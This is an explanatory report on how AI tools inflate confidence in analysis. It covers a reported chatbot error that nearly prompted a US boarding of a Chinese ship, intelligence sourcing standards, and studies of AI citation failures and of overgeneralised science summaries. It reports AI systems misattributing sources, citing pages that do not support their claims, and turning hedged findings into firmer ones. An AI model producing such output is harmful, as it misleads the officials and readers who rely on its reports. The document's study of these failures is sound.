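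None of these changes is large, but two make the evidence look stronger than it is, and another appears in the line a hurried reader is most likely to see.

### The two steps judged by the standards

The first four standards in ICD 203 are a good way to see what went wrong, whether or not the directive formally bound this analyst. The finished report is not public, so the standards can be applied only to the steps that CNN's sources described.

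Once the chatbot merged its materials, a reader of its answer could not tell whether the word "nuclear" came from the manifest, an intercept or a web page. That matters because an intercepted call in which the shipper names the goods is strong evidence, while an article about the shipping company's other customers is hardly evidence at all. Naming the chatbot as the source would have been honest but would not have supported the claim, since the chatbot had no access to the ship.

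The claim also mixed evidence with judgment. Smugglers don't write "nuclear weapons components" on a manifest. If the list contained, say, vacuum pumps (an invented example), then the pumps are evidence, and what they are for is a judgment that depends on the model, the buyer and the destination. Enrichment plants use vacuum pumps, and so do food packers. A report that kept the two apart might have read:

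> The manifest lists forty vacuum pumps. Pumps of this kind can be used for uranium enrichment or food packaging. We have not identified the buyer.

That paragraph contains the alternative explanation and shows what to find out next. Nobody would board a Chinese ship on the strength of it.

Uncertainty is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because the report may have included a "probably" or a confidence level. What can be worked out is how uncertain a claim like this ought to be. Imagine that one ship in a thousand on the route carries nuclear components. The chatbot flags 90 percent of those ships, but it also flags 2 percent of the innocent ones. (All these numbers are invented.) A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.02, or 45, which sounds impressive. The odds after a flag are

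1/999 × 45 = 0.045,

or about 4 percent. In the vocabulary of ICD 203 there would be "almost no chance" that the ship was carrying the components.

The answer depends heavily on why the analyst was looking at this ship. If earlier intelligence had made the odds 1 to 9, the same flag would raise them to 5 to 1, or 83 percent, which is "very likely". So a commander who received the report needed to know what had drawn attention to the ship and how often the tool raises false alarms. The office may not have that rate, because measuring it requires testing the chatbot on cargoes whose contents are already known.

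### Authority borrowed from a format

The second use of AI was to put the findings into a report template. Analysts have always used templates, and this step need not have added anything false; the report may have been a faithful summary of what the chatbot had produced. But it reached its readers as an ordinary intelligence report, and the officials who examined it later had to discover for themselves that AI was involved. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. This is confidence inflation even without overstated wording, because the claim gained authority from its appearance.

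Readers have reason to trust a report's format, because for a long time it was real evidence of how the report came about. Writing one took hours or days, and the author had to fill in the sources, answer a reviewer and defend the conclusion. Many weak findings never made it into a finished report. A commander could therefore infer from the format that somebody had probably checked the content.

The odds rule shows what happens to that inference when formatting takes almost no effort. Suppose analysts have properly checked half of their findings. They turn 90 percent of the checked findings into formal reports, but only 5 percent of the unchecked ones, because writing them up exposes the gaps. The format then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18, and a reader who sees it can be 95 percent sure that someone did the checking. If every analyst then gets a tool that formats anything in seconds,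 and 90 percent of the unchecked findings also become formal reports, the ratio falls to 1. A reader who sees the same format should then be only 50 percent sure.

These numbers are also invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. The effect also harms careful analysts, because commanders who can't tell which reports a person worked on must either trust every report less or keep trusting them all and sometimes be badly wrong.

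The commanders may instead have been cautious, preparing to act on a report they considered weak while someone else checked it, because a ship can move away and a suspected nuclear shipment is a grave matter. If so, the format did little to mislead them, and the check worked. The Maritime Executive calls the outcome merely a misuse of resources because officials caught the error in time. CNN's account fits this explanation less well, because the closer look came only just before the planned operation, and an armed boarding of a Chinese vessel is a drastic thing to prepare on a hunch. Still, nobody has publicly asked the commanders how much they believed the report, so the format's influence is a plausible inference from the sequence of events.

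Stricter templates would not solve the problem. If an office required every report to have a source summary statement, a confidence level and a paragraph on alternatives, an LLM would fill them in fluently. Those features reassure readers because a human analyst usually had to think to produce them, but an LLM can write "we have moderate confidence, based on multiple sources" whether or not anyone has assessed the sources. A report could then appear to meet ICD 203 while violating it, and it would be more convincing than the one about the ship.

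### The check that would have come earliest

The officials who stopped the operation examined the intelligence behind the report. The analyst could have done so before asking AI to format anything, by reading the relevant lines of the record that supposedly identified the cargo. Of all the possible checks, this one would have caught the error earliest, while it was still an answer in a chat window that no one else had seen.

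The analyst had to see the document itself, not just a citation, because an LLM can invent citations, as the Air Force unit at Air University warned. If the document did not exist, or the chatbot could not point to one, the analyst had reason to stop. If it existed but listed only some ambiguous equipment, the analyst could have reported the evidence and the judgment separately.

This check has limits. Smugglers forge manifests, so a correct reading of a false document would still mislead. An analyst may lack clearance for some of the intercepts a system searched, although then they shouldn't vouch for the conclusion either. People who are tired or in a hurry also skip checks, particularly when the tool's earlier answers were right.

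Later safeguards are therefore worth having, although each would have come after the analyst's own check, when more people already believed the claim. If analysts had been required to cite AI output as such, every reader would have known where the identification came from, and someone might have asked about it days earlier. A reviewer could have requested the underlying record before the report circulated, or a commander's staff could have done so before the planes took off. A second AI system that checked drafts against the standards might have flagged a missing source statement, but it would not have corrected the description of the cargo unless it also opened the records.

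### The case for speed

US officials want these tools in part because the agencies collect far more raw intelligence than people can read. According to The Jerusalem Post, AI can also speed up battlefield decisions about which targets to strike or which forces to move, and officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day fights China or another adversary that could stay ahead of it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy for adopting AI faster and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A memo announcing the strategy describes giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at all levels of classification.

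The strategy covers uses from campaign planning to what it calls "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's principles also require its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and its personnel to use them with appropriate judgment. But different organizations use different systems and safety procedures, Schuler reports, citing CNN, and no single standard exists for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before.

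The argument from volume is strong, as the invented shipping numbers show. Suppose that 5,000 ships use the route and five of them carry nuclear components. The chatbot flags four or five of those ships, along with about 100 innocent ones. This is an excellent list of leads, because it narrows 5,000 ships to about 105 and misses at most one that matters. Presenting each flag as a finished report would be disastrous, because about 96 percent of the reports would be false. The same output can be very useful or very dangerous depending on whether readers take it for a lead or a conclusion, and they judge which it is by the format.

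Checking every lead would also take little time. At ten minutes per ship, a person would need more than 800 hours to go through 5,000 manifests, but only about 17 hours to open the records behind 105 flags. The office would keep about 98 percent of the time saved and would catch most errors of the kind that nearly sent Americans onto a Chinese ship. The need for speed is a better argument against long committee reviews than against this check. In an emergency even ten minutes may be too long, but the forces in this case had time to prepare a boarding party and launch aircraft.

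### The CIA's AI reports and "coworkers"

The CIA is going further in the same direction. In April 2026 it disclosed its first intelligence report generated by AI without a human analyst. It also plans AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments for its analysts.

The ship incident gives some reason to doubt that AI coworkers are safer than a report produced without an analyst just because a person stays involved. A human analyst was present for both uses of AI, chose the question, received the answer and sent out the report. That person's involvement may have made matters worse, since readers could assume that an analyst had done an analyst's work. Readers might be more cautious about a report that openly has no human author.

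Delegating key judgments is risky because senior readers often see nothing else. Analysts who write a key judgment themselves have to decide how strong the evidence is, which shows them where it is weak. If they are given a finished draft, they start from a confident, polished sentence, much as the commanders did, and have to trace it back to the evidence. Some will do this carefully, but others will only correct the style, and the edited drafts may look the same either way. The CIA could find out how often analysts skip this check by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many they catch.

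McMahon's 2024 analysis of how AI could meet the tradecraft standards, written for Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests a better division of labor. An AI tool built to his requirements would have listed what the manifest and the intercepts contained, given its inference separately with a source, and explained why an innocent explanation was less persuasive. The analyst could then have checked specific statements. An AI coworker following this approach would deliver the evidence first and leave the key judgment to the analyst, or at least hide its own draft until the analyst had written one. This would be slower than editing the AI's draft, but the analyst would still save most of the time that AI saves on searching and reading.

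### What an investigation could establish

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for an investigation in a letter to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They requested unrestricted access for inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a US strike in Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, this was a different sourcing failure, because analysts are supposed to consider the age of information under ICD 203.

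The senators hold senior positions on the committees that oversee intelligence and defense, but their letter cites public reports for both incidents. On the ship, they wrote of "potential AI-hallucination", whereas some headlines had stated it as fact. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

Inspectors could settle much of what CNN's sources left open. The most useful evidence would be the analyst's prompts, the records the chatbot retrieved, its answer, and the report before and after formatting. Comparing these would show where the nuclear claim first appeared and whether any doubts about it were lost when AI put the findings into the standard format. Inspectors could also rerun the analyst's question repeatedly and count how often the chatbot describes the cargo as nuclear.

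## News answers and cited research reports: do the sources say what the summary says?

The analyst in the ship case would have had to search for the record behind the chatbot's claim. Many AI systems now attach links to their answers, which can spare the reader that search, but the reader still has to check whether the linked page supports the sentence and whether its author was in a position to know.

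### What journalists found in AI news answers

The best evidence on news answers comes from public broadcasters. For BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025 they put the same 30 questions to all four assistants, in 14 languages. Some questions were simple, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", and others were harder, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?". The broadcasters' journalists then graded 2,709 answers on five questions:

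- Is the answer accurate, including its direct quotes?
- Do the sources it provides support its claims?
- Does it separate opinion from fact?
- Does it add opinions and attribute them to the broadcaster?
- Does it give a non-expert enough context?

For each question, journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Significant issues with sourcing were the most common, affecting 31 percent of all answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and context at 14 percent.

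| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, which falls from 31 to 18 percent without it. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, and in 54 percent it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to Radio France" with a link to another outlet. The test may have encouraged such claims, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini may have complied by naming the broadcaster. People who ask questions without that request might see fewer of these claims.

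EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round appears to have followed, so the latest figures describe assistants from mid-2025. Assistants were already improving by then. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study to 37 percent in the EBU study.

The broadcasters also have a stake in the result. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. Their journalists were partly grading how the assistants treated the journalists' own employers. Some of the findings hardly depend on judgment, though, such as whether an answer contains a link. The bigger limitation is that the journalists graded only AI answers, so we can't tell from the study whether a hurried human writer would have done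 better.

### Four failures behind a link

Suppose a briefing for a city council contains the sentence "Street robberies fell 12 percent because of the new cameras", followed by one or more links. The citation can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What the council finds on opening the links |
|---|---|
| The page does not exist | An error message |
| The page does not support the claim | An article about the cost of the cameras, with no crime figures |
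| The page supports a weaker claim | Robberies fell 12 percent in streets with cameras and 9 percent in streets without them |
| Several citations have one origin | Three news sites that all repeat the camera maker's press release |

Invented pages are the easiest to detect. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Most of those pages probably never existed, though the archive may have missed a few real ones.

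Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight simpler systems. Google's agent had the highest rate of the ten, 13.3 percent, but OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5 percent, lower than six of the simpler systems. Long reports therefore don't have to contain a higher share of invented links.

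Dead links are easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for testing their own links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1 percent for each model, including a drop from 16 percent to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1.

A working link is a poor guide to whether the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with links to answer 130 research questions. Software split the reports into sentences and fetched the cited pages. An LLM then judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were relevant, but the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for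 Claude Opus 4.5.

A reader who spot-checks citations will often miss the bad ones. If 77 percent of the citations are good and the bad ones are scattered at random, someone who carefully reads three cited pages has a 46 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Someone who only checks that the pages exist and look relevant will nearly always be satisfied.

Onweller and colleagues varied the number of steps, such as searches, that two models could take. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though the pages stayed just as relevant. A decision-maker therefore has no reason to trust the individual sentences of a report more because it draws on many pages, and perhaps some reason to trust them less.

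These support rates are probably too low. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant to cite. It also compared each sentence with its cited pages separately, so a sentence that took one fact from each of two pages could fail against both. An "uncertain" verdict also counted as a failure. And an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because the evidence may be on a page that the model read but didn't cite. Still, even after a generous correction, many sentences would not be supported by their links, and the models tested were recent.

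A pass-or-fail test is poorly suited to catching the third failure, where the page supports something weaker. For example, when Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page as stating that the gesture was one of Musk's appeals to extremist groups. Wikipedia attributed that view to "some media outlets" and gave a single reference, to a paywalled *Le Monde* article. Gemini omitted the attribution and didn't link to the page, which would have helped readers notice the omission. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

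*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses a finer scale that gives each claim 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. It reports both the average score and the share of claims with full support. Both are needed because reports with the same average can mislead a council in different ways. A report with ten partly supported claims and one with five fully supported and five unsupported claims both average 0, but the share with full support is 0 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second. The first report overstates everything a little, and a spot check may not seem alarming. Half the claims in the second are unsupported, but checking a few links would soon expose them.

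### Many links, one origin

A reader can check every page carefully and still miss the fourth failure, because each page may fully support the claim while repeating the same original source. This is the Curveball problem with web pages in place of intelligence reports. It arises easily online, where newspapers reprint agency stories and websites rewrite each other's articles. An AI tool asked about the Chinese ship could have cited ynet, The Maritime Executive and The Jerusalem Post, all of which were retelling CNN's report.

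In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33 percent of them, several pages were cited in support, but all came from a single origin. Another 27 answers had no valid citation or only one supporting source. Excluding those 27, the share with a single origin was 37 percent.

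The rate is high for answers that were all correct, and checking only the answers would have missed every case. It comes from one product and from questions with short factual answers, so the rate for long reports could be higher or lower. Tencent staff took part in the research, and they had good access to the logs and no obvious reason to make their own product look bad.

To count origins, someone has to trace each page back to where its information began. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) turns this into a rule for AI systems that keep records of what they have read. Each claim *u* has a set of origins, *R*(*u*), found by following its sources back until there is nothing further to follow. Two claims *u* and *v* are independent only if both sets contain something and they have no member in common:

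*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅, *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅ and *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅.

In the invented city, all three news articles are based only on the press release, so none of them corroborates another. An article based only on police records would count as independent.

The rule is strict, since two articles that share the press release fail it even if each reporter also interviewed a different police officer. That strictness is reasonable because it avoids false agreement. A more serious problem is that the rule works only on recorded links. If a website copies the press release without mentioning it, the system will treat the website as a new origin.

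Some cited pages may have no traceable origin because an AI system wrote them. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found AI-generated text among the pages that AI search engines cite, including some on government websites. It could not determine whether the government pages were good or poor. Such a page might accurately summarize good documents, but a reader would have to find those documents to check.

### A true citation to an unsuitable source

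Even when the link works and the page fully supports the sentence, the council can be misled if it doesn't know who made the claim. The camera maker may never have seen the police data (access), it profits if other cities buy cameras (motive), and its earlier figures may have turned out wrong (record). A link to the press release doesn't provide any of this information, and a link to a newspaper that reprinted the release doesn't even show the company's name.

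The broadcasters saw several cases of this kind. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who graded the answer pointed out that these pages don't mention the constitutional changes that let Putin stay in office. When Germany's DW asked what Nvidia is famous for, half of Gemini's sources came from Nvidia. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website. According to Czech Radio, the army's secret service had named the site as a spreader of Russian disinformation. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained that assistants cite personal blogs and social media posts alongside established news organizations without indicating that they differ in credibility.

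All of these sources have some use. The Kremlin is a good source for what the Kremlin claims, and Nvidia is a good source for what Nvidia sells. But the reader needs a few words about the source beside the claim. For example, "robberies fell 12 percent" should become "robberies fell 12 percent, according to the company that sells the cameras".

### What the intelligence rules require

US intelligence analysts have to supply those few words. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206, the companion to ICD 203) says they must add a numbered note whenever they name a source or a judgment depends on one. The note should lead to the most original source that has the information in usable form. Under this rule, the council's briefing would cite the press release, or preferably the police data, instead of three newspapers.

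Each note must also come with a source descriptor, a brief account of the source's access, motives and other factors that affect its quality. If the text names the source, the descriptor should also appear there, so that a hurried reader will see it. Analysts must indicate and explain any substantial change to a descriptor that came with an intelligence report. An LLM that shortens "a defector with indirect access" to "a defector" leaves out a fact the reader needs to judge the evidence.

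ODNI also wants analysts to use the source summary statement to point out which sources meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other. Analysts can't do this honestly without knowing which reports share an origin.

ICD 206 also allows analysts to list further reading, but discourages doing so merely to show how much research they did. Perplexity's answer to a question about the "Gulf of America" listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used three. One of the other six was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the claims.

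The rules make an exception for crises and time-sensitive military operations, where mistakes can do serious harm. An agency may then send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days. Nobody has said whether this exception applied to the report about the Chinese ship, but a boarding would have been over long before the sourced version arrived. Agencies also remove the sourcing from reports for the public, so outside readers can't make the checks that the directive allows officials to make.

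### Citing AI output

In December 2024, ODNI added rules for AI in ICS 206-01, its standard on public and commercial information. The standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network, and did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research. Analysts now have to document any AI tool they use. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the tool's name and version, its relevant settings, the origin of its training data, and measures of its performance.

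The standard also covers companies that resell other people's data. When a provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. An AI search tool is in much the same position, since it collects other people's pages and rewrites them. If it followed the same rule, its citations would direct readers to the original pages.

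However, one of the standard's own examples falls short of this. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces a sample descriptor for a generative AI source. It names an imaginary platform and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. The prompt is useful because it shows what the analyst asked for, but asking for citations doesn't ensure that the articles exist or contain the history. Other parts of the full citation may give the model's version and performance. The reader would then know a good deal about how the text was produced, but still not who vouches for its facts.

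### Is an LLM a source?

ICD 206 defines a source broadly to include any document, data record or web page that provides material for analysis, so a page of chatbot output qualifies. In its guide to the newer standard, Pangea Research argues that AI tools should be treated much like human informants. It compares a tool's training data to an informant's access, its accuracy rate to the informant's reliability, and its known errors and biases to the informant's limitations.

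The comparison works well for a program that identifies ships in satellite images. The program produces a new observation, somewhat as a radar does, and readers can use its error rate to judge how far to trust it. The comparison works badly for an LLM that summarizes three articles about street robberies, because the LLM has no access to the robberies themselves, and its training on other text doesn't provide any. Its error rate is also hard to state as one number. Rao and colleagues found that 4 percent of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave were dead when it answered questions about mathematics, and 17 percent when it answered questions about medicine. Motive is also hard to assess, because an LLM has nothing to sell, but the wording of a prompt can push it toward the answer the user seems to want.

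An LLM that summarizes sources is better described as a process applied to them, like translation. Curveball's debriefing notes were translated twice. Readers needed to know this because each translation could have introduced errors, but nobody would have counted the translators as two more witnesses. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* fits this view, since it defines AI systems by what they do with inputs from people and machines.

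If an office files an AI summary as a source, another analyst or AI system may later retrieve it along with the articles it summarizes and count it as further support. But an accurate summary gives almost no new evidence to someone who has already read the articles (its likelihood ratio is about 1). Under the rule in *Stored Is Not Supported*, the summary has the same origins as the articles, so it can't corroborate them.

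An LLM sometimes produces claims that are in none of the documents it was given, which is the strongest reason for calling it a source. It may have learned them in training or made them up, so there is nothing else to cite. The citation should then name the LLM, but a decision-maker should treat the claim as a lead until somebody traces it to a document or a person. An LLM can also find a pattern across thousands of records that no single record contains. Such a pattern is a real finding, and the reader needs the records and the method, as with any statistical calculation.

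A briefing can cover both the source and the process in a few sentences:

> Street robberies fell 12 percent where the new cameras were installed, according to the company that sells them, which has not published its data. Three newspapers carried the figure, all from the company's press release. An AI system found and summarized the articles, and a staff member has read the press release.

The council now knows that it has one interested source, and that the police are the people to ask.

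## Summaries of scientific papers: findings made broader than the evidence

A briefing can link to the right page, describe its author fairly and still claim more than the author found. The line about the blood pressure drug overstated the finding by leaving out that the trial had tested only healthy young men.

A summary that says a drug works, without saying it was tested only in healthy young men, inflates confidence even if it never uses a word like "certainly". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trial makes it 90 percent probable that the drug works in healthy young men, and that 60 percent of such drugs that work in young men also work in older patients. If the drug can't help older patients unless it helps young ones, the probability that it works on the geriatric ward is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. In ICD 203's terms that is a "roughly even chance", but a summary that leaves out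 the young men can lead a manager to think it is "very likely".

### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often LLMs make findings broader than the evidence supports. They had ten models summarize 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Three of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. With repeat runs and different instructions, this produced 4,900 summaries.

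Two researchers then coded each original and each summary. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75 percent", if it was in the present tense, or if it recommended an action. These are examples of each change:

| Change | Original | LLM summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific patients become a whole category | Patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis got more blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin | "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations |
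| Past tense becomes present | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| Description becomes advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "Government communicators should consider" more formal designs |

Changing a result from past to present tense makes it seem to apply to coffee drinkers in general rather than only to the people in the study. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from LLMs, and largely agreed with the other two. The researchers compared each conclusion with the wording of the original and did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true.

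### How often the models did it

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models only on the medical abstracts, 20 percent of which already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that contained a broad conclusion under each of three instructions.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
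| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The study's best-known result, that the three weakest models overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, comes from subtracting the originals' 20 percent from those models' figures. The results are therefore net of cases where a model narrowed a finding. With the plain request, for example, DeepSeek broadened 29 abstracts and narrowed 3.

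Newer models generally did worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, reached only 41 percent. The Claude models did best, and none differed significantly from the originals. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote broad conclusions for 40 of the 100 abstracts, twice as many as the originals had, and the sample may have been too small to confirm the difference.

The high rates also depend on the field. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a broad conclusion, which left little room for a model to increase the count. GPT-4 Turbo raised it by 3 there and by 30 in medicine. Medical journals often require cautious wording, and the models were worst at preserving it where the original abstracts were most carefully worded.

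Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the plain request, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the instruction works like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The instruction also never mentioned scope, and a model can get every number right and still broaden a finding by changing "was" to "is". That might explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made broad conclusions more likely.

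All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are history.

### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Peters and Chin-Yee compared LLM summaries of 100 full articles with expert summaries of the same studies, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, but the LLMs' conclusions were. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the expert ones.

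An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. Here is an invented example:

| | Broad conclusion | No broad conclusion | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 human summaries | 30 | 30 | 30/30 = 1 |
| 60 LLM summaries | 50 | 10 | 50/10 = 5 |

The odds ratio is 5/1, or 5, but broad conclusions are only about 1.7 times as common in the LLM summaries (83 percent) as in the human ones (50 percent). The study's abstract gives its ratio as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will take to mean that nearly five times as many LLM summaries have broad conclusions. That would be roughly right only if broad conclusions were rare. Even if just 10 percent of the human summaries had one, a ratio of 4.85 would imply 35 percent of the LLM summaries, or 3.5 times as many.

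The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.06 to 7.70, so chance in the selection of articles is unlikely to explain the gap. The interval does not account for the choice of models, which affects the ratio a great deal. The study's regression results imply a ratio of about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek, but only 2 to 6.5 for different batches from GPT-4 Turbo. The ratio also excludes Claude, the model family that had done best on abstracts, because no Claude model summarized full articles.

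### When a broader summary is a worse one

The main objection is that the study counts departures from cautious wording against a model, even when they make the summary more useful. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, points out that abstracts are among the most cautiously worded parts of a paper. In the discussion section, scientists routinely go further and explain what their results might mean. Readers of a summary expect some of that explanation too, but the study marks a model down for supplying a reasonable inference.

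This is right about the coding, which gives every broad conclusion the same weight. The line about coffee would mislead few people. The study's example of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, is more serious. In the original, a weekly dose controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for them, although the word "safe" does not appear in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote. A health service deciding whether to pay for the drug needs to know how long the trial lasted and that it compared the drug with a placebo, not a rival treatment. The rates therefore show how often the wording grew broader, but not how often a decision-maker would have been misled.

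The comparison with people is similarly limited because experts wrote the *Journal Watch* summaries for other doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that press officers might exaggerate more. Utrecht University's publicity for their study is an example. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that LLMs produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases, although the study measured breadth and not accuracy. Still, the experts also had to interpret the articles for busy readers, and they did so without making significantly broader claims.

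The study also tested only three instructions, none of which asked the models to keep the past tense or state who was studied. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the past tense but did not test whether asking for it works.

### How laypeople, scientists and LLMs read the same claim

Whether a broad sentence misleads depends partly on who reads it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. They also ran the questions 50 times each on ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared in one of three forms: an unquantified claim ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), the same claim in the past tense, or a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how credible the conclusion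 was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

The table shows how far each group's ratings of the unquantified claims differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

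A medical researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk" probably means something narrower than what a minister reading it would understand. An LLM that copies the sentence word for word can therefore pass on a belief the researcher does not hold. Advanced education in another subject may not prevent this, since experts from other fields read the claims about as broadly as laypeople did, although only about 40 such experts were studied.

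The past tense helped less than its advocates hope. Laypeople still interpreted past-tense claims much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Naming the group studied, as in "in forty healthy young men", might work better, but the experiment did not test this.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a solid result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64 percent chose "this study suggests" and 6 percent chose the unquantified claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the unquantified claim in 52 percent of its runs, on the grounds that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", even though its ratings of how widely the unquantified claims apply were the highest of any group, so a model's ratings may not predict how it will write.

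### What changed in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 study on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the study's three instructions on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably get the same broadening, but used only one article, the study itself. Larger tests of related problems suggest that inflated claims have persisted. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), three models summarized clinical trials for different audiences. Their worst fault was adding claims that the trial record did not support, and they tended to present the results favorably.

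Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes in certainty rather than scope, so their test detects "may cause" becoming "causes" but not the omission of a patient group. Five models, most of them small, summarized 500 abstracts, and an LLM judged whether each claim had become firmer or weaker. Between 15 and 25 percent of the claims had changed, and they became firmer 3 to 11 times as often as they became weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio of firmer to weaker claims, so the Claude models' good record in 2025 may not hold for every version or every kind of exaggeration. These figures are provisional because the researchers thoroughly checked their LLM judge against human readers only on single sentences.

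Larger models did a different task, rewriting single scientific findings as newspaper sentences:

| Model | Became firmer | Became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 erred mostly toward caution here. But when it paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it made 16 percent of them firmer and 3 percent weaker. An office therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious with one kind of document will be cautious with another.

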